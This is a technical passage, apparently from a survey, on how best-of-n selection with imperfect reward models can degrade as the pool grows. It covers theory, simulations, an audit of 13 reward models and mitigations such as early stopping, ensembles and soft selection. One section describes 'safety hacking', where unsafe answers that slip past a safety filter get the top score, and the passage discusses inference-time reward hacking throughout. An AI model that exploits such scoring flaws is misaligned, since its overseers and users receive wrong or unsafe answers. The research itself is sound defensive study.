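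Small pools follow a different rule. With two answers, selection matters only if one is right and the other wrong. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, and q the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one. The accuracy of best-of-2 is p² + 2p(1 − p)q, which is higher than p exactly when q is above one half. Pairwise accuracy thus determines whether the second answer helps, while the upper tails determine what happens in very large pools. These two conditions give four patterns, shown here for bell-shaped scores:

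| Right answers' scores, compared with wrong answers' | Second answer | Very large pools | Typical accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher mean, wider spread | Helps | Approaches 100% | Rises throughout |
| Higher mean, narrower spread | Helps | Approaches 0% | Rises, then falls |
| Lower mean, wider spread | Hurts | Approaches 100% | Falls, then recovers |
| Lower mean, narrower spread | Hurts | Approaches 0% | Falls throughout |

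### Slow improvement in the good case

Even when accuracy approaches 100% as the pool grows, it does so much more slowly than with a perfect selector, which fails only if the pool contains no right answer. For n independent answers, each right with probability p, the chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ, so doubling the pool squares the failure rate. If the model is right 30% of the time, a perfect selector fails 0.3% of the time with 16 answers and 0.001% with 32.

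With an imperfect selector, a larger pool adds wrong answers as well as right ones, and any wrong answer might get a very high score. For bell-shaped scores, Yano and colleagues show that the failure rate falls roughly as a power of the pool size n. If the right answers' spread is r times that of the wrong ones, a direct calculation in their appendix gives an exponent of r² − 1, while a simpler approximation in their main text gives 2(r − 1). With r = 1.2, the appendix's exponent is 0.44, so doubling the pool cuts failures by about a quarter. A higher mean score for the right answers reduces failures somewhat further.

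If the spreads are equal, the exponent is zero and only the difference in means helps. Gui and colleagues prove that the failure rate then falls more slowly than any power of n.

### The crossover for bell-shaped scores

The second pattern in the table, where accuracy rises and then falls, is the one most likely to mislead a developer, because small tests look good. Setting the two groups' highest scores equal gives an estimate of when the wrong answers catch up:

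n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²) )

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong answers and have a spread of 1. If the wrong answers have a spread of 1.3, the selector orders 73% of right–wrong pairs correctly, and n* is about 259. If their spread is 1.1, it orders 75% of pairs correctly, and n* is about 5 × 10²¹, far larger than any practical pool.

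The next table gives the exact accuracy of best-of-n for these two selectors, calculated numerically for a model that is right half the time.

| Pool size | Wrong answers' spread 1.3 | Wrong answers' spread 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 61% | 62% |
| 4 | 68% | 72% |
| 16 | 71% | 82% |
| 64 | 69% | 86% |
| 256 | 64% | 89% |
| 1,024 | 57% | 90% |

The selectors differ by about two points in pairwise accuracy and one point in best-of-2, but by 33 points with 1,024 answers.

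In this example n* is a poor guide to the peak pool size. With a spread of 1.3, n* is 259, but accuracy peaks at about 16 answers and doesn't fall back to the 50% of a random pick until the pool has between 3,000 and 4,000. The peak comes early because the calibration curve starts to fall long before the top wrong answers score as high as the top right ones. The share of right answers is highest at a score about 2.4 points above the wrong answers' mean, near the 95th percentile, and falls at higher scores.

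The formula is also only a first approximation. It puts the highest of 1,000 draws at 3.7 spreads above the mean, while the true average is 3.2. Yano and colleagues call n* a "leading-order" estimate of the best pool size, though they report that it agreed well with the best size in their simulations. The estimate may be closer in other settings.

Small errors in the measured spreads also change n* a lot. If a developer measured the wider spread as 1.25 instead of 1.30, the formula would give an n* of about 3,000. If they measured it as 1.35, n* would be 59.

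Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for quality that varies by degree. If scoring errors follow a bell curve but are larger at some quality levels than at others, the highest scores eventually come from the level with the largest errors as the pool grows. If the worst answers have the largest errors, best-of-n eventually does worse than a random pick. In their simulations of this case, a selector could rank as many as 82.8% of pairs correctly and still give worse results in larger pools.

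### Scores from six reward models

Yano and colleagues tested their account on a public dataset with 10,000 recorded answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and an answering model. The problems come from two math benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH), a formal proof benchmark (MiniF2F) and a competitive programming benchmark (CodeContests). Six reward models, chosen from the top of the RewardBench 2 rankings, scored all the answers.

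Right answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases, but wrong answers usually had the wider spread. The four patterns would apply as follows if the scores were bell-shaped:

- In 71% of cases, accuracy would rise and then fall.
- In 18%, it would rise throughout.
- In 10%, it would fall throughout.
- In about 1%, it would fall and then recover.

These figures show how often the conditions for each pattern were met, not how often accuracy fell. For the four reward models with printed results, average accuracy over all problems kept rising as the number of answers grew to 8,192. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Qwen3, for example, accuracy rose from 33.5% with 32 answers to 39.5% with 8,192.

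The difference arises partly because n* can be very large. The table applies the formula to that selector's average statistics in three settings.

| Problems and answering model | Difference in means | Spread, right answers | Spread, wrong answers | n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 3.9 | 1.5 | 2.7 | About 125 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.5 | About 25,000 |
| MATH, Pythia 12B | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.5 | Practically infinite |

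These figures are rough because they average over many problems. But they suggest that a safe pool size for one task or answering model may be unsafe for another, even with the same selector.

Another reason is that real scores often aren't bell-shaped. For this Skywork model, the scores of Pythia 12B's wrong answers on MATH passed a statistical test for a bell curve only 9% of the time. In the other two settings, the scores of both groups had a longer tail on the low side. Some of the wrong answers' extra spread therefore comes from very low scores, which can't make best-of-n pick a wrong answer. A formula that uses the overall spread will overstate the risk that a wrong answer scores highest.

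Results from the largest pools are also limited as evidence. When the researchers drew 8,192 answers from a stored set of 10,000, the pool included the set's highest-scored answer more than half the time, so accuracy on a single problem mostly reflected whether that one answer was right.

### Stopping early without labels

A developer who has the answers checked can find a good pool size by measuring accuracy, but in ordinary use nobody knows which answers are right. Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs only the scores:

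1. Draw at least 32 answers and score them.
2. Fit two overlapping bell curves to the scores. Treat the one with the higher mean as the right answers and the other as the wrong ones.
3. If the lower group has the wider spread, calculate n* from the fitted means and spreads.
4. Stop once the number of answers drawn reaches n*. Otherwise continue to the planned pool size.
5. Return the highest-scored answer drawn so far.

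The rule assumes that the two fitted groups are right and wrong answers. The scores aren't enough to confirm this, and the groups might instead reflect something like answer length. The rule also assumes that right answers score higher on average. It does the most harm when wrong answers have the higher mean and the narrower spread, because it then stops just before accuracy would recover. This happened in 1.4% of cases. Requiring a gap of at least one point between the means would cut that to 0.4%, but the rule would then cover only 57% of the cases where stopping could help, down from 71%.

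The next table shows the results for a planned pool of 8,192 answers. The last three columns cover only the problems on which accuracy declines in large pools.

| Reward model | All problems, no stopping | All problems, early stopping | Answers saved | Declining problems, 32 answers | Declining problems, no stopping | Declining problems, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 28% | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
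| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 21% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 28% | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| RewardBench 2 model, Llama 3.1 8B | 34.3% | 35.0% | 32% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

The rule cuts computation by a fifth to a third with almost no loss in overall accuracy. It is less successful at preventing the decline. On the declining problems, it is more accurate than using the full pool but always less accurate than stopping at 32 answers. That fits the example above, where accuracy peaked long before n*. However, a fixed limit of 32 would lower accuracy over all problems by three to six points.

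The researchers also compared their rule with five versions of an earlier stopping method by Kalayci and colleagues (2025). With an average of 32 answers per problem, all six were about equally accurate. With an average of 256, the new rule reached 33.2% accuracy, compared with 31.6% to 32.5% for the others.

### Unsafe answers that pass a safety filter

The same competition can occur between safe and unsafe answers. Many systems use a safety model to remove answers that look harmful, then return the highest-scored of the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies what happens when the filter lets some unsafe answers through. It uses the term "safety hacking" for cases where the system returns one of these unsafe answers.

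The bounds depend on how many safe and unsafe answers pass the filter and score above a given level. If 1% of the model's answers are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, the system returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time when it samples 100 answers and at least 99% of the time when it samples 500.

Best-of-n selection can return an unsafe answer even when the filter and the reward model are both very accurate on average. Wachi and colleagues construct an example with only two possible answers, in which the unsafe one passes the filter and scores slightly higher than the safe one. If the model gives the unsafe answer 0.1% of the time, the filter's root-mean-square error is only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. But with 3,000 draws, the system returns the unsafe answer 95% of the time.

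In a simulation, 39% of answers were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the remaining 60%. The unsafe answers had much lower true quality, but the noise in their scores was five times as large. The system returned an unsafe answer 2.3% of the time with one draw and 99.96% of the time with 8,192. When both groups had the same noise, the rate fell to zero by 32 draws. A large pool was therefore harmful only when the unsafe answers' scores had the longer upper tail.

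The next test used real models and 714 harmful requests from three public collections. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each request, and Llama Guard 3 filtered them. Two reward models, Beaver and Skywork, each ranked the remaining answers. The HarmBench classifier judged which answers were unsafe, so the results depend on its accuracy. The rates below exclude cases in which the filter rejected every answer.

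| | 1 answer | 256 answers, Beaver | 256 answers, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| System returns an unsafe answer | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| Because no safe answer passed the filter | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Because an unsafe answer outscored the safe ones | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |

Here, a larger pool almost always contains a safe answer that passes the filter, which removes most of the original failures, but it also gives unsafe answers more chances to get the highest score. The second effect was larger with Beaver, and the first was larger with Skywork. The answers and the filter were the same, so the difference must come from how the two reward models ranked the answers. Among the answers that passed, the unsafe ones had the longer upper tail of scores under Beaver, while the safe ones did under Skywork.

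When the researchers filtered with ShieldGemma instead of Llama Guard and ranked with Beaver, the rate rose less, from 12.1% to 14.8%. The increase again came from unsafe answers outscoring safe ones. When both kinds had passed the filter, an unsafe answer had the highest score 35% of the time.

Wachi and colleagues also tested a more cautious rule, which chooses at random among the answers that pass the filter, giving more weight to higher scores. They prove an upper limit on its rate of unsafe answers that does not grow with the pool. In the main simulation, the rate was about 2% at every pool size. But the rule cannot correct the filter's mistakes, and it loses some of the benefit when the reward model ranks safe answers highest. With Skywork and 256 answers, it returned an unsafe answer 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the top score.

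## An audit of the top of the ranking across 65 task and reward-model pairs

Simulations show that overrated wrong answers can make a large pool worse than a small one, but developers also need to know how often this happens with real reward models and whether a test can predict it. Gui and colleagues work out which kinds of scoring error can cause a decline, then audit 13 reward models on five tasks, for a total of 65 pairs.

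### When a larger pool can do worse

Extra answers do harm only if the calibration curve falls somewhere. Gui and colleagues prove the stronger result that, as the pool grows, the average quality of the chosen answer cannot change direction more often than the curve does. If the curve rises to a single peak and then falls all the way to the highest scores, quality also rises to a single peak and then falls as the pool grows.

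As the pool grows, the part of the curve that matters moves upward. Once the falling part outweighs the rising part, each further answer gives the falling part still more weight. If the curve has one peak, a developer can therefore stop at the first pool size where another answer doesn't help, because no larger pool will do better.

Average quality over many prompts may have several peaks, for example if quality peaks early on easy prompts and late on hard ones. The stopping rule can then end the search too soon.

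As the pool grows without limit, average quality approaches the curve's value at its top end, so the limit depends on what kind of answer gets the highest scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), by Khalaf and colleagues, had already derived conditions under which optimizing too hard for an imperfect score inevitably lowers quality. Gui and colleagues build on that work by asking how the distribution of scoring errors affects the top of the curve.

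### Three kinds of scoring error

Suppose that a score is true quality plus a random error that does not depend on quality, and that quality has an upper limit. A very high score may then come from a good answer with a large error or a bad answer with an even larger one. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

For example, suppose right answers are worth 1, wrong answers are worth 0, and half of the model's answers are right. An answer that scores 10 is either right with an error of 9 or wrong with an error of 10. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the answer is almost certainly right.

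The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak than a bell curve, and its tails shrink by the same factor with each equal step outward. With a scale of 1, an error of 9 is 2.7 times as likely as an error of 10. For Student's t with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, the ratio is only 1.5.

The table shows the chance that an answer is right, given its score. The useful comparison is down each column, because the three distributions also differ in overall spread.

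| Score | Bell curve | Laplace | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 73% | 51% |

With bell-shaped errors, a higher score is always stronger evidence that an answer is right. Best-of-n keeps improving toward the best possible quality, although the gains become very small. With Laplace errors, the evidence stops getting stronger above a certain score. Quality then levels off above that of a random pick but below the best possible, so sampling more answers wastes computation but does no harm.

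When errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, because it probably comes from an extreme error, and wrong answers are as likely as right ones to have such errors. As the pool grows, the average quality of the selected answer therefore approaches that of a random pick. If some smaller pool did better than a random pick, there must be a best pool size, and enlarging the pool beyond it makes the selected answer worse on average.

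In Gui and colleagues' calculations for Student's t errors, with half of the answers right, the best pool size is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five. It increases because more degrees of freedom mean lighter tails. Mixing even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors into well-behaved ones also eventually makes selection worse as the pool grows, but the decline starts at a larger pool size when the share is smaller.

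*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) made the heavy-tail argument earlier, though it mainly studied reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence. It proved that if errors are heavy-tailed, a model can score arbitrarily high with almost no KL divergence while its answers are no better than before.

They also analyzed a simpler method, close to best-of-n, that keeps only answers scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, average quality returns to its unfiltered level if the errors have much heavier tails than quality does. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit. Gui and colleagues study quality with an upper limit, add the Laplace case and express the results in terms of pool size.

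### Errors that are largest for bad answers

These guarantees depend on the errors being independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which quality follows a bell curve. Answers within one standard deviation of the average have bell-shaped scoring errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But as the threshold rises, the selected answers become average, because almost all of the extreme scores come from mediocre answers with large errors.

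This is the same effect as in the previous section, where the highest scores eventually come from the quality level with the widest errors. Suppose again that half of the answers are right, but that errors have a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones. The selector orders 67% of right–wrong pairs correctly, and an answer that scores 2 has a 67% chance of being right. That chance falls to 45% at a score of 3, 14% at 4, and 1.5% at 5.

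A right answer needs an error four times its usual size to score 5, while a wrong answer needs one only two and a half times its usual size. Right answers score one point higher on average, but this advantage matters less as scores rise. With a large enough pool, best-of-n would almost always return a wrong answer, although a random pick would be right half the time.

### Simulations with pools of up to 512

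Gui and colleagues tested the theory on simulated answers whose quality was uniformly distributed. They tried each kind of error at six levels of correlation between score and quality, from 0.5 to 0.95, with 20,000 pools for each combination. They counted a decline only if the 95% confidence interval for the drop from the peak to 512 answers was entirely above zero.

| Scoring errors | Prediction for an unlimited pool | Result up to 512 answers |
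|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Best possible quality | Still rising at all six correlations |
| Laplace | Levels off above a random pick | No clear decline |
| Student's t, 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom | Same as a random pick | Declines at all six correlations |
| Student's t, 30 degrees of freedom | Same as a random pick | Still rising at all six correlations |
| Bell curve, widest for the best answers | Best possible quality | Highest at 512 at all six correlations |
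| Bell curve, widest for the worst answers | Worst possible quality | Declines at four of six correlations |

The results fit the theory, as expected, because the simulated errors have the distributions that the theorems assume. They are more useful for showing how long a decline can take to appear, as in the case with 30 degrees of freedom.

A higher correlation between score and quality delayed the decline and made it milder. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 answers to 32 and cut the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality. With six degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak was at 128 answers and the loss was 0.02.

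When the worst answers had the widest errors, the losses were much larger. At a correlation of 0.5, quality peaked at four answers and had fallen by 1.94 standard deviations at 512. The best possible answer was only 1.73 standard deviations above the average, so by then the selected answer was worse than a random pick.

The upper limit on quality also matters. When Gui and colleagues let quality follow a bell curve with no limit, 17 of the 54 main combinations declined, compared with 24 when quality was limited. Without a limit, an exceptionally good answer can outscore one with an exceptionally large error.

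### Four reward models on pools of 256 math answers

The next test used real answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wrote 256 for each of 500 MATH problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems. Four reward models scored them: three Skywork models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 project. All four scored the same answers, so any difference in their results comes from the scoring.

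When the reward models received both the question and the answer, as usual, none showed a statistically clear decline on either set of problems. When Gui and colleagues left out the question, the Tulu model's best pool size on MATH fell from 64 answers to 4, and accuracy dropped by 6.0 points between 4 answers and 256 (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.8).

Leaving out the question also changed the format of the conversation. The answer appeared as a message from the user, whereas the reward model normally scores a reply from the assistant. The reward model's failure at the top of the ranking could therefore have come from the format rather than the missing question. So the researchers tried two more versions that kept the usual format. One replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", and the other paired each answer with the question from a different problem.

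| Input to the Tulu model | Pairwise accuracy | Accuracy of the top 1%, compared with all answers | Best pool size | Loss from best size to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points (not significant) |
| Answer only | 58.1% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Question omitted, usual format | 69.8% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points (not significant) |
| Wrong question, usual format | 61.3% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 point (not significant) |

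Restoring the usual format eliminated the clear decline even though the question was still missing, so the missing question can't fully explain the decline, and the unusual format probably contributed. A wrong question lowered pairwise accuracy almost as much as the answer-only format did, but the top 1% of answers stayed better than average and the loss was small.

Pairwise accuracy was also a poor guide to the loss on GSM8K. With the answer only, the Tulu model ordered 56.9% of GSM8K pairs correctly, a slightly lower percentage than on MATH, but lost only 0.2 points after its peak. GSM8K problems are easier, so the pools may have contained fewer wrong answers for the model to pick.

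In the failing case, the highest-scored answers were slightly shorter than the rest and contained fewer equations, so a preference for long answers does not explain the decline. They were also 2.6 points less likely to put the final answer in a box. The grading program looked for that box, so some of the decline may come from answers that were right but badly formatted.

This failure extended below the extreme top. In the answer-only condition, the Tulu model's exact peak was at three answers, which corresponds to a calibration curve that turns near the 75th percentile of scores. With the question included, the curve turned near the 98.6th percentile. An ordinary test can easily detect a fault that affects about a quarter of all answers, and pairwise accuracy did fall sharply.

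### Thirteen reward models on pools of 32 answers

The main audit uses public data from a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). As Frick, Li and colleagues, in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, describe it, the relevant part has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, all labelled right or wrong. The prompts come from five tests:

- MATH, for mathematics
- MMLU-Pro, for general knowledge
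- GPQA, for graduate-level science
- MBPP-Plus, for short Python programs
- IFEval, for following precise instructions

Four language models wrote the answers, and all 32 answers to a prompt came from the same model, as in ordinary best-of-n. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* generally excludes prompts that a model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. Selection can make a real difference on the remaining prompts, so gains and losses on PPE are probably larger than on an unfiltered set.

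Gui and colleagues compared the accuracy of the four highest-scored answers in each pool with that of the whole pool. A negative difference means that the top eighth of the ranking is less accurate than a random pick. The difference was negative for six of the 65 pairs (9%). All six were on MBPP-Plus, so nearly half of the 13 reward models tested on code had a negative difference.

| Reward model on MBPP-Plus | Pairwise accuracy | Accuracy of the top eighth, compared with all answers | Best pool size | Loss from best size to 32 |
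|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-RM-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only one of the 65 pairs, which uses Eurus-RM-7B, shows a statistically clear rise and then fall in performance as the pool grows. A second answer helps, but larger pools do worse than a single answer. For the four models with a best pool size of 1, selecting among two or more answers does worse than returning a single answer without scoring it. This loss is less certain for InternLM2-1.8B than for the other three.

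These results fit the previous section's rule that a second answer helps only if the selector orders more than half of the right–wrong pairs correctly. The two models with a best pool size of 2 order just over 50% of these pairs correctly, and the four with a best pool size of 1 order less than 50% correctly.

The table also limits what the audit can show about the top of the ranking, because none of the six models ranks ordinary answers well and fails only on the highest-scored ones. Four rank wrong programs above right ones more often than not, and the other two are barely better than chance overall.

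#### Polished programs that don't work

The code failures were already visible in 2024. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* includes a chart of best-of-n results on MBPP-Plus in which many reward models get worse as the pool grows.

Gui and colleagues compared the wrong programs in the top eighth with other wrong programs. Those in the top eighth were about 13% longer, with about three more lines. They were slightly more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function and to document it. They were also 13 percentage points more likely to come with an explanation outside the code, and 13 points less likely to include examples or checks.

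This description doesn't prove that the reward models favored polish over correctness, but length is a plausible part of the explanation. The PPE researchers included a baseline that ranks longer answers higher. It ordered only 31% of pairs correctly on MBPP-Plus, compared with 48% to 52% on the other four tests. A preference for longer answers would therefore do far more harm on these programs than on the other tasks.

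The result also depends on which language model wrote the programs. With programs by Llama 3 8B, the top eighth under Eurus-RM-7B was 13.0 points better than average. With programs by Claude 3 Haiku, it was 12.7 points worse, and accuracy fell by 17.8 points between the best pool size and 32. The other five reward models also had a good top eighth for some language models and a bad one for others. A developer therefore can't classify a reward model as safe or unsafe for code in general, and would have to test it on answers from the language model it will be used with.

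Starling-RM-7B shows why looking at the scores alone isn't enough. Kwa and colleagues found that its scores for 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B Chat roughly followed a bell curve, which they took as a good sign that its errors were light-tailed. If those errors had also been independent of quality, best-of-n could not have declined. But on MBPP-Plus, best-of-n did harm from the second answer onward, so the errors were probably related to quality, with the model tending to overrate wrong programs more than correct ones.

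Kwa and colleagues suspected a similar dependence in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, where quality fell in large pools. But they could not rule out that Gao's reward models simply had heavier-tailed errors than the ones they had tested themselves.

### Predicting harm from the top of the ranking or from all pairs

If only the top of the ranking matters, a measure of the top should predict harm better than pairwise accuracy does. Gui and colleagues tested this by splitting the prompts for each of the 65 pairs into two halves. They used one half to calculate the measures and choose the best pool size, then checked on the other half whether limiting the pool to that size beat best-of-32. They then swapped the halves and repeated the test, for 130 tests in all.

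The limit gave a statistically clear gain in nine tests, eight on MBPP-Plus and one on GPQA. The table shows how well three measures predicted which tests these would be. AUC, called AUROC in the second section, is the chance that a test where the limit helped gets a higher risk rating than one where it didn't. Average precision is higher when a list sorted by risk has few false alarms near the top, and a random order would have an average precision of about 0.07.

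| Measure | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the top eighth, compared with all answers | 0.983 | 0.825 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.972 | 0.747 |
| Spread of the highest scores, without labels | 0.355 | 0.057 |

The measure of the top is slightly ahead of pairwise accuracy, but the difference is not significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.003 to 0.042 for AUC and from −0.015 to 0.215 for average precision. Pairing each of the 9 positive tests with each of the 121 negative ones gives 1,089 comparisons, of which the measure of the top gets about 19 wrong and pairwise accuracy about 30.

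Even this small lead depends on how many answers count as the top. With the top two instead of the top four, average precision is 0.749, nearly identical to the figure for pairwise accuracy. With the top eight, it is 0.771. When Gui and colleagues chose how many answers to count for each pair using only data from the other pairs, they nearly always chose two.

Pairwise accuracy probably did so well because it was near or below 50% in all six bad cases. The pools were also small. In a pool of 32, the four highest-scored answers appear in 118 of the 496 pairs, or 24%, so a serious fault among them lowers pairwise accuracy noticeably. Pools of 32 provide almost no evidence about much rarer faults, such as one confined to the top 0.1% of scores.

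The audit therefore neither supports nor contradicts the claim that only the top of the ranking matters in large pools. In pools of this size, a developer who checked only pairwise accuracy would have found nearly all of the same problems. The clearest example of a selector that ranks pairs well overall but fails in larger pools is still the simulated one with 82.8% accuracy, in which the worst answers had the widest errors.

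Neither measure predicted the size of the gain well. Both had a rank correlation of about 0.25 with the gain on the other half of the prompts.

### Limiting the pool size

Gui and colleagues turned the audit into a rule for choosing the pool size. If the top eighth is worse than average on one half of the prompts, the rule uses the pool size that gave the best accuracy on that half. Otherwise it keeps all 32 answers. They compared this rule with soft selection, which picks one of all 32 answers at random, giving more weight to higher-scoring ones. They tuned the strength of that weighting on the same half of the prompts.

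| Gain in accuracy over best-of-32 | All 65 pairs | Six pairs with a bad top eighth |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on pool size | 0.85 points | 9.24 points |
| Soft selection | 0.68 points | 9.16 points |

The two methods are practically equal, differing by 0.17 points over all 65 pairs, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Nearly all of the limit's overall gain comes from the six bad pairs, where a gain of 9.24 points averages out to 0.85 points over all 65. On the other 59 pairs, the limit made almost no difference on average.

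The gains on individual pairs range from 3.9 points for Skywork to 17.1 for InternLM2-7B. Four of the six gains, all but those for Skywork and InternLM2-1.8B, remain statistically significant after a correction for testing many pairs at once.

For the four models whose best pool size is 1, limiting the pool size means not using the reward model. Switching to a different reward model would probably help more. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B ordered 74% of the MBPP-Plus pairs correctly and Athene-RM-70B ordered 68%, and neither is among the six with a bad top eighth. Limiting the pool size is more useful for a model like Eurus-RM-7B, which has some value in a small pool, though its best size was only two answers.

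### What the measure adds and what it costs

The main advantage of measuring the top of the ranking is that it shows which pool sizes are at risk. The top eighth matters most in pools of about eight answers, the top sixteenth in pools of about 16, and so on. Pairwise accuracy is a single number not tied to any pool size, so a developer can use it to detect a problem but not to tell at what pool size the problem will start to matter.

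Gui and colleagues also point out that their measure stays the same if the scores are rescaled without changing their order. This is useful when comparing reward models with different scales, but pairwise accuracy has the same property, so it is an advantage only over methods that depend on the size of the scores.

Both measures need labels for true quality. The PPE audit labelled 32 answers for each of up to 512 prompts per task, or up to about 16,000 labels per task. An audit of a single reward model could use far fewer, because it needs labels only for the top few answers and for a random sample to estimate the average. However, each reward model would have a different top few, so testing several models is easier when every answer is labelled. Fully labelled pools also let a developer calculate best-of-n accuracy directly for every pool size, instead of approximating it with the measure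 of the top.

Labels are easy to get when a program can check the answers, as with math problems and code, but take more work when people have to judge them. The scores alone are not a good substitute for labels. In the audit, the spread of the highest scores had an AUC of 0.355, no better than guessing, because it doesn't show whether the answers with those scores are right or wrong.

A good result also holds only for pools up to the size tested, so best-of-n performance could still decline on the 59 pairs without a bad top eighth if the pools grew to hundreds of answers.

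The models are also old. Gui and colleagues cite research from 2026, but the PPE data are from 2024. The answers come from Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and the 13 reward models are from the same period. Newer language models write better code, and newer reward models may judge it better, so the share of failures on code could be quite different today. The three Skywork models in the math test are from 2025 and showed no clear decline in pools of up to 256 answers, but Gui and colleagues did not test them on code.

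## Selection rules that rely less on the top score

Limiting the pool size protects against an overrated answer. Other rules keep the whole pool and change how the system chooses from it. In the audit, one of these rules, soft selection, did about as well as limiting the pool size.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a math problem whose answer is 42, and two reward models each score every attempt from 0 to 1.

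| Attempt | Final answer | Score | Second model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| B | 42 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| C | 42 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| D | 36 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| E | 17 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

Plain best-of-n uses only the first column of scores and returns attempt E, which is wrong.

### Averaging several reward models

An early remedy was to score every answer with several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine the scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues studied this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). In the example, averaging the scores puts attempt A first (0.69) and attempt E second (0.675), so the system returns A's answer, 42. A more cautious version uses each answer's lowest score, which puts A far ahead of E (0.68 against 0.40).

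This works only because the second reward model doesn't share the first one's mistake. If the second model had scored attempt E at 0.90, both versions would have returned 17.

Each model's error has a part that all the models share and a part of its own. Averaging over k models divides the variance of the separate parts by k but leaves the shared part unchanged:

variance of the average error = shared variance + separate variance / k

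Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces the errors that are independent between models, but not the errors they share. If the two kinds contribute equally to the error variance, averaging five models cuts the variance by 40%, and no number of models can cut it by more than half. Reward models trained on the same preference data are likely to overrate the same kinds of answers, and a large pool will contain some of those answers.

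Later work treats ensembles as a partial remedy. In a paper from the same year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* lists them among methods that have "varying success" and add computation. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) suggest adding ensembles to their selection rule in future work.

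### Choosing at random, weighted by score

Soft best-of-n draws and scores n answers as usual, then picks one at random, giving more weight to higher scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines the chance of picking answer i as

P(i) = e^(rᵢ/T) / (e^(r₁/T) + … + e^(rₙ/T))

where rᵢ is its score and T is a setting called the temperature. A temperature near zero gives plain best-of-n, and a very high one gives a random pick. At T = 0.2, the system returns attempt E 53% of the time, one of the three correct attempts 38% of the time, and attempt D 9% of the time.

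Because the temperature is fixed, selection doesn't keep getting stricter as the pool grows. The distribution of returned answers approaches a limit, the best possible trade-off between average score and KL divergence from the model's ordinary answers. For scores between 0 and 1, the paper proves that the KL divergence from that limit is at most sinh²(1/(2T))/n. At T = 0.2, this bound is under 0.04 with 1,000 answers. At T = 0.1, getting the bound that low takes about 150,000 answers.

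If a selector wrongly gives one answer in 1,000 the highest score, plain best-of-n with a pool of 1,000 returns such an answer 63% of the time. If the other scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, soft best-of-n at T = 0.2 returns one only about 0.5% of the time, however large the pool becomes. But its answers then average the 81st percentile of scores, about the same as with best-of-4.

In *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between soft best-of-n and the model's ordinary answers is at most log(n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−1/T))). This bound never exceeds 1/T, which is 5 nats at T = 0.2. For plain best-of-n, the divergence grows with log n. The researchers conclude from theory and experiments that soft selection reduces the harm from large pools, especially when the selector is poor.

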